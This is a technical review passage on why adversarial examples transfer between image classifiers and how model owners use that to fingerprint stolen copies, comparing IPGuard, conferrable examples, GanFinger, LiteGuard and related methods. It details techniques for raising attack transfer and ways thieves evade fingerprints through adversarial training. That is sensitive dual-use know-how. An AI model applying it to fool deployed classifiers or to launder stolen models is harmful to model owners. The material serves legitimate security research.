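If the other model's margin is 1, attacking it directly by moving against $v$ takes a step of length 1. If the cosine between $v$ and $w$ is 0.3, a step of the same length against $w$ lowers the margin only to 0.7, and the attack needs a step about 3.3 times as long to succeed. If the cosine is zero, no step is long enough, and if it is negative, the attack increases the other model's margin in favor of the right answer.

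A cosine of 0.3 is far above chance. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. At that cosine, the transferred step would have to be roughly 50 times as long as a direct one. If small changes transfer, the two models must have learned related weights.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, extended this calculation to curved boundaries by treating each model's loss as approximately linear near the image. If an attacker moves the image a distance $\epsilon$ along the gradient of the source model's loss, the other model's loss $\ell$ rises by approximately

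$$\Delta\ell\;\approx\;\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is now the angle between the two models' loss gradients. The length of the gradient, $\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert$, indicates how vulnerable the other model is to any attack. The cosine is the fraction of a direct attack's effect that the transferred attack achieves.

To test this, Demontis and colleagues trained simpler and more complex versions of several kinds of classifier to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. The source model and the model under attack were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images. Transferred attacks came closer to matching direct ones when the two models' gradients were better aligned. Experiments on detecting malicious Android applications gave similar results.

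They also found that simpler source models produced examples that transferred better, even after training on only a fifth of the data. Their explanation is that a complex model's loss has many small peaks, whose positions depend on the training images. An attack on such a model tends to stop at a nearby peak that other models do not share. A simple model has fewer of these peaks, though the attacker has to change the image more, often visibly. An owner making a fingerprint cannot choose a simpler source model, because it has to be the network they want to protect.

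### Boundaries that lie close together

A gradient gives only one direction of attack. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many mutually perpendicular directions each raise a model's loss enough to change the label, and how many of these also fool another model. The squared cosines between a gradient and a set of perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1. If a direction needs a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient to change the label, at most $1/\alpha^2$ perpendicular directions can do so, which limits the number to 44 when $\alpha$ is 0.15.

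For one fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions per image, of which 25 also fooled a deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. Two convolutional networks, which are closer to the models people usually fingerprint, shared far fewer directions. The first had an average of 15 per image, of which only 2 also fooled the second, although random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

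They also measured the distance between different models' boundaries. Digits were on average 1.64 from the source network's boundary in the direction of an attack, and the two networks' boundaries were 0.32 apart. So an attack that goes about a fifth further than it needs to fool the source network will, on average, cross both boundaries. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together in other directions, including the direction from one digit towards another of a different class. This helps explain why independent models matched so often on FGSM's images in the IPGuard experiments.

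### What the models have in common

The data partly explains why different models have nearby boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues computed the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, then shifted each test image along the difference between the two, away from its own class. They used no model to make these changes, but accuracy still fell from 98% to 39% for a linear model, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network and from almost 100% to 76% for a convolutional one.

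The same researchers also constructed a case in which transfer fails. They marked two central pixels in every image so that the product of their values revealed the digit. A linear model cannot use a product, so it did not use the marks, while a quadratic model relied on them. Both models were accurate and easy to fool, but an attack on one had no effect on the other. Without the marks, attacks transferred between the two kinds of model more than 60% of the time. Two models can therefore be equally vulnerable without sharing weaknesses if they rely on different patterns.

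*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that ordinary networks mostly rely on the same patterns, including many that people cannot see. It calls a pattern a useful feature if it helps predict the correct label, and a non-robust one if a small change to the image can reverse what it predicts. Training rewards any pattern that improves accuracy. On this account, networks trained on similar data will learn similar non-robust features, and an attack that alters those features will work on all of them.

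Their main experiment began with a trained network and a set of photographs. They altered each photograph slightly so that the network gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored it under that label. To a person, the stored pictures look mislabelled, such as a cat labelled "truck". They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, the new network scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were random. In a harder version, all the images of a class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on their visible content would consistently give wrong answers in the test. The new network still scored 43.7%. The small alterations must have contained information that also helps identify real photographs of the chosen class.

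Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures. Shared features would produce this pattern, though five architectures are not many. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who designed alterations that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them.

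*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the claim that non-robust features are useful. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. This objection matters more for the nature of the features than for transfer, because classifiers that all learn the same shortcut will share the resulting mistakes, whether or not the shortcut has any wider use.

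More recently, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) attributes adversarial vulnerability to how networks store features. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. This overlap, called superposition, lets evidence for one concept leak into others. An attacker can exploit the leaks by changing many seemingly irrelevant parts of the input, each in proportion to its effect on the gap between two classes.

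They tested this on an artificial task in which each input lists evidence for several classes and the right answer is the class with the most. The network had to compress the evidence into fewer numbers than there were classes. They trained copies from different random starting weights and varied how strongly the classes' evidence was correlated in the data:

| Correlation in the data | Arrangement of the classes inside the networks | Attacks that transferred |
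|---|---|---|
| None | Different in each network | 5% |
| Between pairs of classes | Partly shared | 33% |
| Across all classes | Nearly identical | 98% |

Since nothing else differed, the experiment links transfer directly to the structure of the data. The arrangements had to match only up to a rotation, so two networks can share every weakness without having similar weights. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

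The transfer rates come from the artificial task. For image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues show that separately trained vision transformers have similar patterns of overlap between classes, with "cat" close to "dog", for example. This would help explain why independent networks so often choose the same wrong label, as Lukas and colleagues observed. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. They also revise one point in the account of Ilyas and colleagues, arguing that whether a feature is fragile depends on how the network encodes it as well as on the feature itself.

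### Where the explanations conflict

The explanations largely describe different stages of one process. Patterns in the data determine which features networks learn and how the networks arrange them, and the features determine the gradients and decision boundaries. In the artificial task, the best direction of attack is exactly the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so networks that arrange their features in the same way have aligned gradients.

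The linear formula fits large image classifiers less well. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five networks trained on ImageNet. Untargeted examples made on one network fooled each of the others in 61% to 95% of cases, even though the networks' gradients were almost perpendicular. Under the linear formula, attacks should hardly transfer between such networks.

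The likely reason is that the formula holds only for small steps, and these were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 out of 255 brightness levels. Liu and colleagues note that the gradient changes dramatically over such distances. When they mapped the labels around one photograph, the correctly labelled region had much the same outline for all five networks. For large networks, the distance between boundaries therefore seems to predict transfer better than the angle between gradients at the starting image.

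Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, can make attacks transfer better. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares which parts of an image different classifiers are most sensitive to. Ordinary classifiers had almost no similarity to one another or to adversarially trained ones. Adversarially trained classifiers resembled one another, even across architectures, and attacks transferred more strongly among them. Among these classifiers, plain PGD worked about as well as the strongest specialised transfer attack tested. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) similarly found, across 36 architectures, that examples from adversarially trained models transfer significantly better than those from ordinary models.

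These results are hard to explain if all transfer comes from non-robust features, since adversarial training discourages networks from using them. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes. Perhaps a robust network can be fooled only through patterns that most classifiers depend on. If so, an owner who fingerprints an adversarially trained model should expect more accidental matches with competitors' models that were also adversarially trained.

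*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) suggests that transfer may have no single cause. For one type of attack on these detectors, which classify images as real or fake, transfer depended more on whether the source and target models shared an architecture. For another, it depended more on whether they shared pretraining and training data. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect a poor match between the two models rather than greater robustness in the target.

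### Raising transfer deliberately

There are many ways to make adversarial examples transfer better, and most try to keep the attack from relying on peculiarities of the source model. Repeating FGSM in small steps shows why this is necessary. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks under the same conditions, using 1,000 images, a ResNet-50 as the source, and changes of up to 16 of 255 levels per pixel. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified, counting any wrong label.

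| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| With momentum and variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% |

Taking ten steps instead of one made the attack almost perfect on the source model, a ResNet-50, but less effective on every other model. The extra steps had overfitted the image to the ResNet-50, much as a network can overfit its training data.

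Momentum counters this by letting each step depend on earlier ones. The attack keeps a running total $g$ of the gradients and moves each pixel by the sign of the total:

$$g_{n+1}=\mu\,g_n+\frac{\nabla_x L(x_n,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(x_n,y)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{n+1}=x_n+a\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{n+1}),$$

where $\mu$ controls how much of the past to keep, $a$ is the step size, and the attack limits the total change as PGD does. Gradients that point the same way at every step accumulate, while those that keep reversing largely cancel. Variance tuning goes further by correcting each gradient towards the average over nearby images. Both methods favour directions that work throughout a neighbourhood, and those are more likely to work on another network too.

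Input transformations apply the same idea to the image. Before computing each gradient, the attack randomly resizes, pads or shifts the picture, or mixes it with another, so that the alteration has to still work after these changes. Maho and colleagues measured the benefit among 48 ImageNet models. On their scale, 1 means a transferred attack needs alterations as small as those of a direct attack with full access, and 0 means it does no better than an attack using only queries. Random resizing and padding scored 0.52 at best, compared with 0.27 for the best ordinary attack. The choice of source model mattered even more. When the source was picked at random, the average score was below zero.

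Attackers can also use several source models at once, expecting that an image that fools all of them will probably fool another. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) combined four source models with input transformations and tolerance to small shifts, and the resulting images fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, give a theory of why attacking several models together improves transfer. They treat the source models as a sample from a larger population. The attacker raises the average loss over the sample but wants a high average over the population. The gap between the two is like the gap between a network's performance on training data and on new data, and they recommend similar remedies: more models, more varied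 models, and simpler ones if the attack is overfitting. The experiments of Demontis and colleagues agree with the last recommendation. One term in the bound on the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so halving that term takes four times as many models.

The case for variety rests on splitting the average loss in two. For squared error, with correct answer $y$ and a model's output $f$,

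$$\mathbb E\big[(f-y)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb E[f]-y\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

Yao and colleagues call the first term vulnerability and the second diversity. For a given average output, more disagreement among the models means a higher loss. But a higher loss does not always mean that more models are fooled. Suppose the correct answer is $+1$ and a negative output is a mistake. If two models output $-1$, both are wrong and the average loss is 4. If they output $-2.5$ and $+0.5$, the average loss rises to 6.25, although only one is wrong. A fingerprint depends on labels, so a theory about average loss applies to it only indirectly.

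### Why a particular wrong label transfers less often

Liu and colleagues were the first to study targeted transfer on a large scale. They took 100 photographs that all five of their ImageNet networks classified correctly and chose a target label for each that was very different from the correct one. When they used a single source model, the other networks gave the target label in only 0% to 4% of cases. Larger changes to the image did not help.

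Using an ensemble made targeted examples transfer much more often. Liu and colleagues altered each photograph to raise the average probability that four of the five networks gave to a chosen label, then tested it on the fifth. GoogLeNet gave the chosen label 11% of the time, VGG-16 24%, and the three ResNets between 38% and 46%. The ResNets' rates were probably higher because the ensemble used against each of them included the other two. Untargeted examples made the same way were far more successful, and the fifth network classified at most 6% of them correctly.

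Targeted attacks are harder partly because they need one chosen label to beat all the others, while an untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if any of 999 wrong labels overtakes the correct one. The region of image space that produces the chosen label is also harder to find. Liu and colleagues examined a plane through that space around one photograph, along a gradient and a random direction, and found that no network assigned more than 21 of its 1,000 labels there. An attack that takes a single step along a gradient will therefore rarely reach a chosen label. Wang and colleagues allow for this difficulty in their benchmark by giving targeted attacks 300 steps and untargeted ones 10.

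Close to the original image, though, related networks may agree on the wrong label even when the attack doesn't target a particular one. As Liu and colleagues moved the photograph in the slice, an anemone fish, along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets first mistook it for an orange. Further from the original, even the ResNets gave different labels.

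## Transfer to stolen copies but not to independent models

Fingerprints in the following three papers are all meant to make the source model's labels carry over to derived models but not to independent ones, though the papers use different terms for this. Lukas and colleagues build fingerprints from a subclass of transferable adversarial examples, and Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *AFA*, also select adversarial examples for how well they transfer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristic Examples*, instead advertise "low transferability", because they use "transferability" only for transfer to independent models and call transfer to derived models "robustness".

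Inputs that do not transfer even to derived models can reveal tampering, but they are no use for detecting theft. Wang and colleagues tested such inputs, called sensitive examples, on pruned copies, which gave the original model's label for only 0.04% of them.

### Scoring an input

For an altered image $x'$, let $T_D(x')$ be the probability that a randomly chosen derived model gives it the source model's label, and $T_I(x')$ the same probability for an independent model. Lukas and colleagues define conferrability as

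$$\mathrm{Confer}(x') = T_D(x')\,\big(1-T_I(x')\big).$$

An image's conferrability is the chance that a random derived model gives it the same label as the source model while a random independent model does not. Suppose the source model labels an altered image of a cat "dog", as do nine out of ten derived models and three out of ten independent ones. The image's conferrability is $0.9\times 0.7=0.63$. It would be 1 if every derived model and no independent model labeled the image "dog".

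The matching rates Lukas and colleagues measured show why a strong attack makes a poor fingerprint. With a small change to the image ($\epsilon=0.01$), the score is $0.85\times(1-0.42)\approx 0.49$, and with a larger one ($\epsilon=0.15$), it is $0.98\times(1-0.75)\approx 0.24$. The larger change raised the matching rate of derived models by 13 percentage points, but it raised that of independent models by 33. An owner would therefore choose the smaller change, even though an attacker who wants to fool as many networks as possible would choose the larger one.

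Conferrability has a drawback as a measure. If half of the derived models and half of the independent models match, the score is 0.25, although the input cannot tell them apart. That is slightly higher than the 0.24 above, which belongs to inputs that do carry some information. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem with their Uniqueness Score, which is simply $T_D-T_I$. The two measures are closely related:

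$$T_D-T_I \;=\; T_D(1-T_I)\;-\;T_I(1-T_D).$$

The Uniqueness Score is therefore conferrability minus the chance of the opposite result, in which the independent model matches and the derived model does not. It is 0 for the useless input, 0.43 for the small change and 0.23 for the large one. It also determines the AUC of a single-input test, which is $(1+T_D-T_I)/2$, or about 0.72 for the small change and 0.62 for the large one.

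A fingerprint does much better than that because it has many inputs. If a model's matches on 100 inputs were independent, chance would typically move its matching rate by less than 5 points, far less than the gap of 43. But adding inputs does not help with an independent model that resembles the source model more than most do, because that model will match more often across the whole set.

Averages can also hide good inputs among bad ones. Two fingerprints could have the same averages, with derived models always matching and independent models matching half the time. In the first, each input fools half of the independent models. In the second, half of the inputs fool all of the independent models and the rest fool none, so the owner could discard the bad half and have a perfect fingerprint. Scoring inputs one by one makes this possible, but it requires a collection of models to score them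 on.

### Why independent models match so often

Even with the small change, independent models matched on 42% of inputs, which Lukas and colleagues attribute to similar classes and shared training data. Similar classes matter less if the owner aims at unlikely labels, as Cao and colleagues did in IPGuard. Shared data is harder to deal with, because an owner cannot control what a competitor trains on and many tasks have one public dataset that everybody uses. The fingerprint therefore has to rely on mistakes that stolen copies learn from the source model's answers and that the data alone would not produce. One way to find them is to include independent models in the search and penalise any mistake they share with the source model.

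### The Conferrable Ensemble Method

Lukas and colleagues do this with the Conferrable Ensemble Method. The owner starts by training 18 stand-ins for derived models and 18 for independent models. Conferrability itself is no use to gradient descent, because the share of models that give a label stays constant until one of them changes its answer, and then it jumps. The method therefore replaces shares with average confidence. For every class $t$, it computes

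$$E_t(x')=\bar p^{\,D}_t(x')\,\big(1-\bar p^{\,I}_t(x')\big),$$

where $\bar p^{\,D}_t$ is the average confidence in class $t$ among the derived stand-ins and $\bar p^{\,I}_t$ is the average among the independent ones. In effect, all 36 networks become one large network whose output for each class is high when copies believe in that class and other models do not.

Suppose the derived stand-ins give an altered cat image an average confidence of 0.55 for "dog" and 0.40 for "truck", while the independent stand-ins give 0.50 and 0.05. The ensemble output is then $0.55\times(1-0.50)=0.275$ for "dog" and $0.40\times(1-0.05)=0.38$ for "truck". Both groups give "dog" higher confidence than "truck", so "truck" is the more promising label for telling them apart, and the search alters the image further towards it.

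The search adjusts the pixels to minimise a loss with three parts. The first is small when the ensemble's highest output is large, whichever class that is, so the owner does not have to choose a target. The second is small when the source model's prediction changes. Without it, the search could stop at an image that the source model still classifies correctly, which is of little use because independent models would probably classify it correctly too. The third is small when the derived stand-ins give the same label as the source model. The stored label comes from the source model, so copies that all gave some other label would not match it.

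Finally, the owner discards every image with a conferrability below 0.95. The pool has 18 copies and 18 independent models. If the score counts labels, a single copy that fails to match, or a single independent model that matches, lowers it to $17/18$, or 0.944. An image then passes only if every copy matches and no independent model does, which still does not guarantee a high score on models outside the pool.

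The method resembles the ensemble attacks that Liu and colleagues used to make targeted examples transfer, but it adds a set of models that the examples must not fool, which an attacker has no reason to include.

### How well it detects extracted copies

Lukas and colleagues tested the fingerprint on ten copies retrained on the source model's labels and ten independent models. It separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard. IPGuard also did poorly against such copies in other tests.

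Even with a perfect AUC on 20 models, the error rate could be substantial. If none of ten independent models reaches the owner's threshold, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. A court or a competitor would want a much larger sample.

The fingerprint also failed to identify some stolen models. It survived distillation, several published extraction attacks and transfer learning in cases where the thief had no access to the owner's dataset. (Transfer learning adapts a network trained for one task to another.) Other cases of transfer learning removed it, and so did adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep the label "cat" when someone makes small changes to a picture of a cat. This makes the stolen model more robust, so the owner's test records a mismatch.

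Later comparisons by other researchers agree on the main points. *Are You Stealing My Model?* (2022), which proposes a rival method, tested conferrable examples and IPGuard on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Conferrable examples identified extracted copies better, mainly because of the conferrability score. When the thief combined extraction with adversarial training, the AUC of both methods fell to nearly 0.5, the level of random guessing.

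Adversarial training can even make copies match less often than independent models do, as IPGuard's results on Tiny-ImageNet showed. The effect was far stronger for a fingerprint made of chains of adversarial inputs. In tests by Geng and colleagues, its AUC was 0.025 against adversarially trained copies of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, but 1.000 against some other modifications of that network. An owner who relied on this fingerprint would wrongly clear thieves who had retrained their copies to resist adversarial examples.

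### Starting from noise instead of photographs

The Conferrable Ensemble Method needs training data, a pool of 36 networks and the computing power to train them. Wang and colleagues use only the source model. Their method starts with an image of random pixels and a random target label, such as "strawberry", and runs projected gradient descent until the loss for that label is below $10^{-6}$. The source model then gives the label a probability above 99.9999%. Pixel values must stay within the valid range, but the total change has no limit because there is no photograph to preserve. The result still looks like noise to a person.

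To help the label survive pruning, they add random noise to the source model's weights while computing each gradient, moving every weight by up to $\delta$ in either direction. The image then has to work for many slightly damaged versions of the network, and they hope a pruned copy will behave like one of these versions. A stronger version of the method averages ten such gradients at every step.

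To reduce transfer to independent models, Wang and colleagues apply a high-pass filter to the image after each step. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, with low frequencies for broad areas of light and colour and high frequencies for fine detail. The filter converts the image into frequencies, sets the lowest ones to zero and converts it back. They remove low frequencies because earlier work on attacks had found that low-frequency alterations transfer better, and Wang and colleagues found that the low frequencies matter most to an ImageNet classifier's loss. At their preferred setting for ImageNet, the filter removes the components whose horizontal and vertical frequency numbers add up to 20 or less, which are about $\tfrac12\times 20^2/224^2$, or 0.4%, of the total.

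They made 100 images of each type on VGG-16 and tested them on pruned copies and on VGG-19, a very similar network that others had trained separately. The table gives the percentage of images that kept VGG-16's label, with the Uniqueness Score in brackets.

| Version | Weight noise $\delta$ | VGG-19 | VGG-16 with 40% of weights pruned | VGG-16 with 80% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 47 | 60 (+13) | 25 (−22) |
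| Weight noise | 0.001 | 60 | 90 (+30) | 60 (0) |
| Weight noise | 0.007 | 95 | 99 (+4) | 98 (+3) |
| Weight noise, averaged gradients | 0.007 | 100 | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| High-pass filter only | 0 | 16 | 69 (+53) | 29 (+13) |
| Filter, weight noise, averaged gradients | 0.001 | 24 | 89 (+65) | 56 (+32) |
| Filter, weight noise, averaged gradients | 0.007 | 98 | 100 (+2) | 100 (+2) |

Without noise or a filter, VGG-19 gave the exact target label to 47% of the images, although ImageNet has 1,000 classes. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, targeted examples from a single network succeeded on other networks at most 4% of the time. Two differences probably explain the gap. Liu and colleagues altered photographs, which still contained evidence for the correct class, while a random image has no competing content. VGG-19 is also very similar to VGG-16. Heavy pruning turned the score negative,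 so a heavily pruned copy of VGG-16 looked less like the original than VGG-19 did.

Adding a little noise to the weights raised the matching rate of pruned copies far more than that of VGG-19. More noise raised both until they were nearly equal. In the most extreme case, every image kept its label on every model, so the fingerprint was perfectly robust but could not identify anything. Wang and colleagues explain that an image made to tolerate greater uncertainty in the weights becomes more general. This fits how attackers deliberately raise transfer by averaging gradients or combining several models. An image that works across a wide range of weight settings is more likely to work on VGG-19 too, even though VGG-19 is not a noisy version of VGG-16.

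The filter had the opposite effect and had little drawback. By itself, it cut VGG-19's matches from 47 to 16, while the copy with 40% of its weights removed matched slightly more often than before. Widening the filter helped only up to a point. When Wang and colleagues removed components up to 30 instead of 20, the best score against 40% pruning fell from 65 to 54.

"Fingerprinting Neural Networks with Transferable Adversarial Examples" also tests the method on a CIFAR-10 network, using 20 independent networks with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. With the best settings, copies with 80% of their weights pruned matched on all the images, but the independent networks still matched on 51% on average. The basic images did worse, at 85% for the copies and 68% for the independent networks. The shared architecture and data make this a hard test, but also a realistic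 one for a company whose competitors follow standard recipes.

On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues compared five pruned copies with seven other public networks and report an AUC of 1 for images filtered with weight noise, at every noise level they tried. An AUC of 1 requires only that every copy match on more images than every other network, so the margin can be small. At $\delta=0.007$, the copies matched on 100 images and VGG-19 on 98. All the derived models in these experiments were pruned, not fine-tuned or extracted. Weight noise imitates pruning reasonably well, but an extracted copy has entirely different weights, so there is no obvious reason the method would work on it.

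### Cheaper ways to get a pool of models

The Conferrable Ensemble Method uses computation mainly to train stand-ins, and the networks that owners most want to protect take the most computation to train. Zhao and colleagues avoid some of this training by using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in a network. Dropout is usually a training technique, but *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2018) describes how attackers can apply it to a finished network. The attacker inserts dropout throughout the network and repeatedly draws random patterns of units to switch off. Each pattern gives a slightly different network without any further training.

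In fingerprinting, such a pool can represent only derived models. Each member has the source model's weights with some units missing, which makes it a good stand-in for a pruned copy, a fair one for a fine-tuned copy and a poor one for a copy trained from scratch on the source model's answers. No member resembles an independent model, so the pool does not help prevent unwanted transfer. This seems risky, because in the VGG experiments weight noise, which has much the same purpose, also raised matches on VGG-19. Zhao and colleagues still report that their examples transferred much better to derived models than to unrelated ones.

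Ren, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *GanFinger*, make a different part of the process cheaper. Instead of running a separate search for each image, they train a generator, a network that takes a photograph and produces the alteration in one pass. A discriminator, trained alongside it, tries to tell altered photographs from originals, which pushes the generator towards changes that are hard to see. Other parts of the loss limit the size of the change and steer the source model towards a chosen wrong label. Conferrability enters through

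$$L_{\text{conf}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'),\,d_i(x')\big)\;-\;\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'),\,g_j(x')\big),$$

where $f$ is the source model, $d_i$ and $g_j$ are derived and independent stand-ins, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much two sets of confidence scores differ. Minimising this draws the copies' scores towards the source model's and pushes the independent models' scores away.

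A pool of stand-in models is still necessary. Ren and colleagues trained 20 independent and 20 derived stand-ins for the generator, and ten more of each to select the final images. To make the problem difficult, they trained the independent stand-ins on the same half of the photographs as the source model, and the derived ones on the other half, labelled by the source model. The shared data made the independent models more like the source model and gave the copies no advantage, so any mistake that passed the selection had probably come through the source model's labels.

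The test score is the share of altered images on which the suspect model matches the source model, minus the share of original photographs on which the two disagree. A suspect that matches on 90 of 100 altered images and disagrees on 5 of the 100 originals scores 0.85, while one that matches on 40 and disagrees on 12 scores 0.28. Altered images count only if the source model labels them differently from their originals. Without this rule, a dishonest owner could submit ordinary photographs as a fingerprint, and independent networks would match on 87% to 90% of them.

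On 186 CIFAR-10 networks, including the 60 stand-ins, GanFinger had an ARUC of 0.847, while the best of four rivals had 0.672. For extracted copies with the source model's architecture, it scored 90% when the thief had seen only labels and 96% when the thief had seen full confidence scores. Copies that had also gone through adversarial training scored between 72% and 86%, much better than the near-chance AUC reported for earlier methods, though these copies had only two rounds of adversarial training after extraction. In the same comparison, the score for conferrable examples in the style of Lukas and colleagues fell sharply as the thief pruned more weights.

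Ren and colleagues report that GanFinger produced its fingerprint in 49 seconds, compared with 163 seconds for IPGuard and almost 16 hours for conferrable examples. They leave out the time needed to train the pool, reasoning that the methods share that step. But IPGuard has no pool, so it is far quicker than GanFinger for an owner who has not already trained 60 networks.

The ARUC rose with the size of the pool, from 0.632 with 5 stand-ins of each kind to 0.726 with 10, 0.791 with 15 and 0.847 with the full 20. It was still rising at 20, so a larger pool might have done better. Reducing the weight of $L_{\text{conf}}$ to a tenth lowered the ARUC to 0.684, nearly as low as the best rival's.

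### Training snapshots and smaller pools

Three methods from 2026 need far fewer stand-ins. The same four researchers developed all three and tested them on their own collections of models. AnaFP and IrisFP, described earlier, use the pool mainly to choose a distance or to rank finished inputs. *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains inputs directly against a pool, as GanFinger does, but can work with a single trained model on each side.

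Yang and colleagues enlarge the pool with checkpoints, the snapshots of a network that developers save during training. For CIFAR-100, they trained each network for 600 passes through the data and kept every 20th snapshot from the 400th pass onwards. The source model's snapshots join the derived set and those of the one other network join the independent set, which requires no extra training. The starting point matters because very early snapshots produce almost random outputs and very late ones are nearly identical to the finished network. In tests with 120 passes, the best results came from starting between the 35th and the 85th.

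LiteGuard also drops the requirement that labels match. Each input $x$ has its own small verifier, which converts a model's output $y$ into a score $v(y)=\sigma(\langle w,y\rangle)$, a weighted sum that $\sigma$ maps to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the input and the weights $w$ together so that derived stand-ins score close to 1 and independent ones close to 0. The owner averages the scores from 100 such input-verifier pairs. This is conferrability with a learned test in place of a fixed label. It works for classifiers and for models that predict a number or generate data. It is best suited to services that return full outputs, since a label alone gives the verifier little information.

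An earlier method, MetaV, trained all its inputs together with one large verifier. This leaves many more parameters to fit, and with a small pool of models the verifier and inputs can overfit to the models in it. On CIFAR-100, with one trained model in each set, MetaV had an AUC of 0.676 and LiteGuard 0.936. When Yang and colleagues replaced LiteGuard's separate verifiers with MetaV's single one, its AUC fell to 0.809, so the separate verifiers account for much of the improvement. On a task that predicts properties of molecules, LiteGuard with five trained models in each set nearly equalled MetaV with 30.

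Snapshots have the same limitation as dropout, because they come from the source model's own training and so resemble modified copies more than distilled ones. On CIFAR-100, LiteGuard's AUC was at least 0.955 for all five kinds of copy that start from the source model's weights, including those fine-tuned on adversarial examples, but 0.786 for distilled copies. The best rival method, a chain of adversarial inputs, reached 0.816 on distilled copies. For a network that predicts a property of proteins, LiteGuard's AUC against distillation was only 0.534. However, the AUC was 0.991 for distilled copies of each of two models that generate data.

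The variety of the pool can matter as well as its size. Yang and colleagues tested AnaFP with a narrow pool, in which every derived stand-in was a fine-tuned copy and every independent one had the source model's architecture. The AUC was 0.912, and it rose to 0.957 when they added distilled copies and another architecture. Further variety brought only a marginal gain, and results levelled off at about six models of each kind. GanFinger was still improving at 20. It probably needs more models because it has to train a generator against its pool, while AnaFP uses its pool to estimate three quantities for each photograph.

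A fingerprinting method may fail to detect a kind of theft even when its pool includes examples of it. AnaFP had trouble detecting distilled copies although its pool contained some, and its AUC fell further, to 0.689, when the thief pruned the network before distilling it. Yet it detected adversarially trained copies well although its pool contained none. Geng and colleagues included three adversarially trained copies in the pool for IrisFP. For one small architecture, its AUC against new copies of that kind was 0.978 when the source model was trained on CIFAR-10 but only 0.577 when it was trained on handwritten digits.

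## Fingerprints that combine responses to many inputs

IPGuard and the Conferrable Ensemble Method check each test input separately and count the matches. Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, object that a single adversarial example reflects only the nearby part of the decision boundary, which extraction may not reproduce. A copy trained on the source model's outputs can give the same label as the source on nearly every photograph but different labels on the chosen test inputs, because its boundary differs near them.

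To test this, they blended pairs of photographs from different classes and adjusted the proportions until the source model's two highest confidence scores were within a millionth of each other, which put each blend on the source model's boundary. Extracted copies tended to give one class a clear lead on these blends. A clear lead doesn't show that a blend is far from a copy's boundary, because scores can change steeply near a boundary. Still, the result suggests that a copy will label many inputs just beyond the source model's boundary differently from the source model.

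Several methods therefore judge a suspect model by a pattern of responses across many inputs, so that a few mismatches matter less.

### One alteration for many photographs

An ordinary adversarial alteration is made for one image. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern $v$ that changes the label of most images when added to them. Formally, for two small numbers $\xi$ and $\delta$,

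$$\Pr_{x}\big[f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert v\rVert_2\le \xi,$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's label for a randomly drawn image $x$. With $\delta=0.2$, the pattern changes the label of at least 80% of images, which is roughly how well the perturbations of Peng and colleagues worked.

The shortest path from an image to the decision boundary is perpendicular to the boundary. A single pattern that pushes most images across, called a universal perturbation, can exist only if these perpendicular directions are related from one image to the next. Peng and colleagues rely on earlier work that found that most of the directions lie in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images, and that universal perturbations lie there too. A universal perturbation therefore depends on the boundary's orientation around many images. Extraction may shift the boundary at any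 one point and still leave this subspace much the same.

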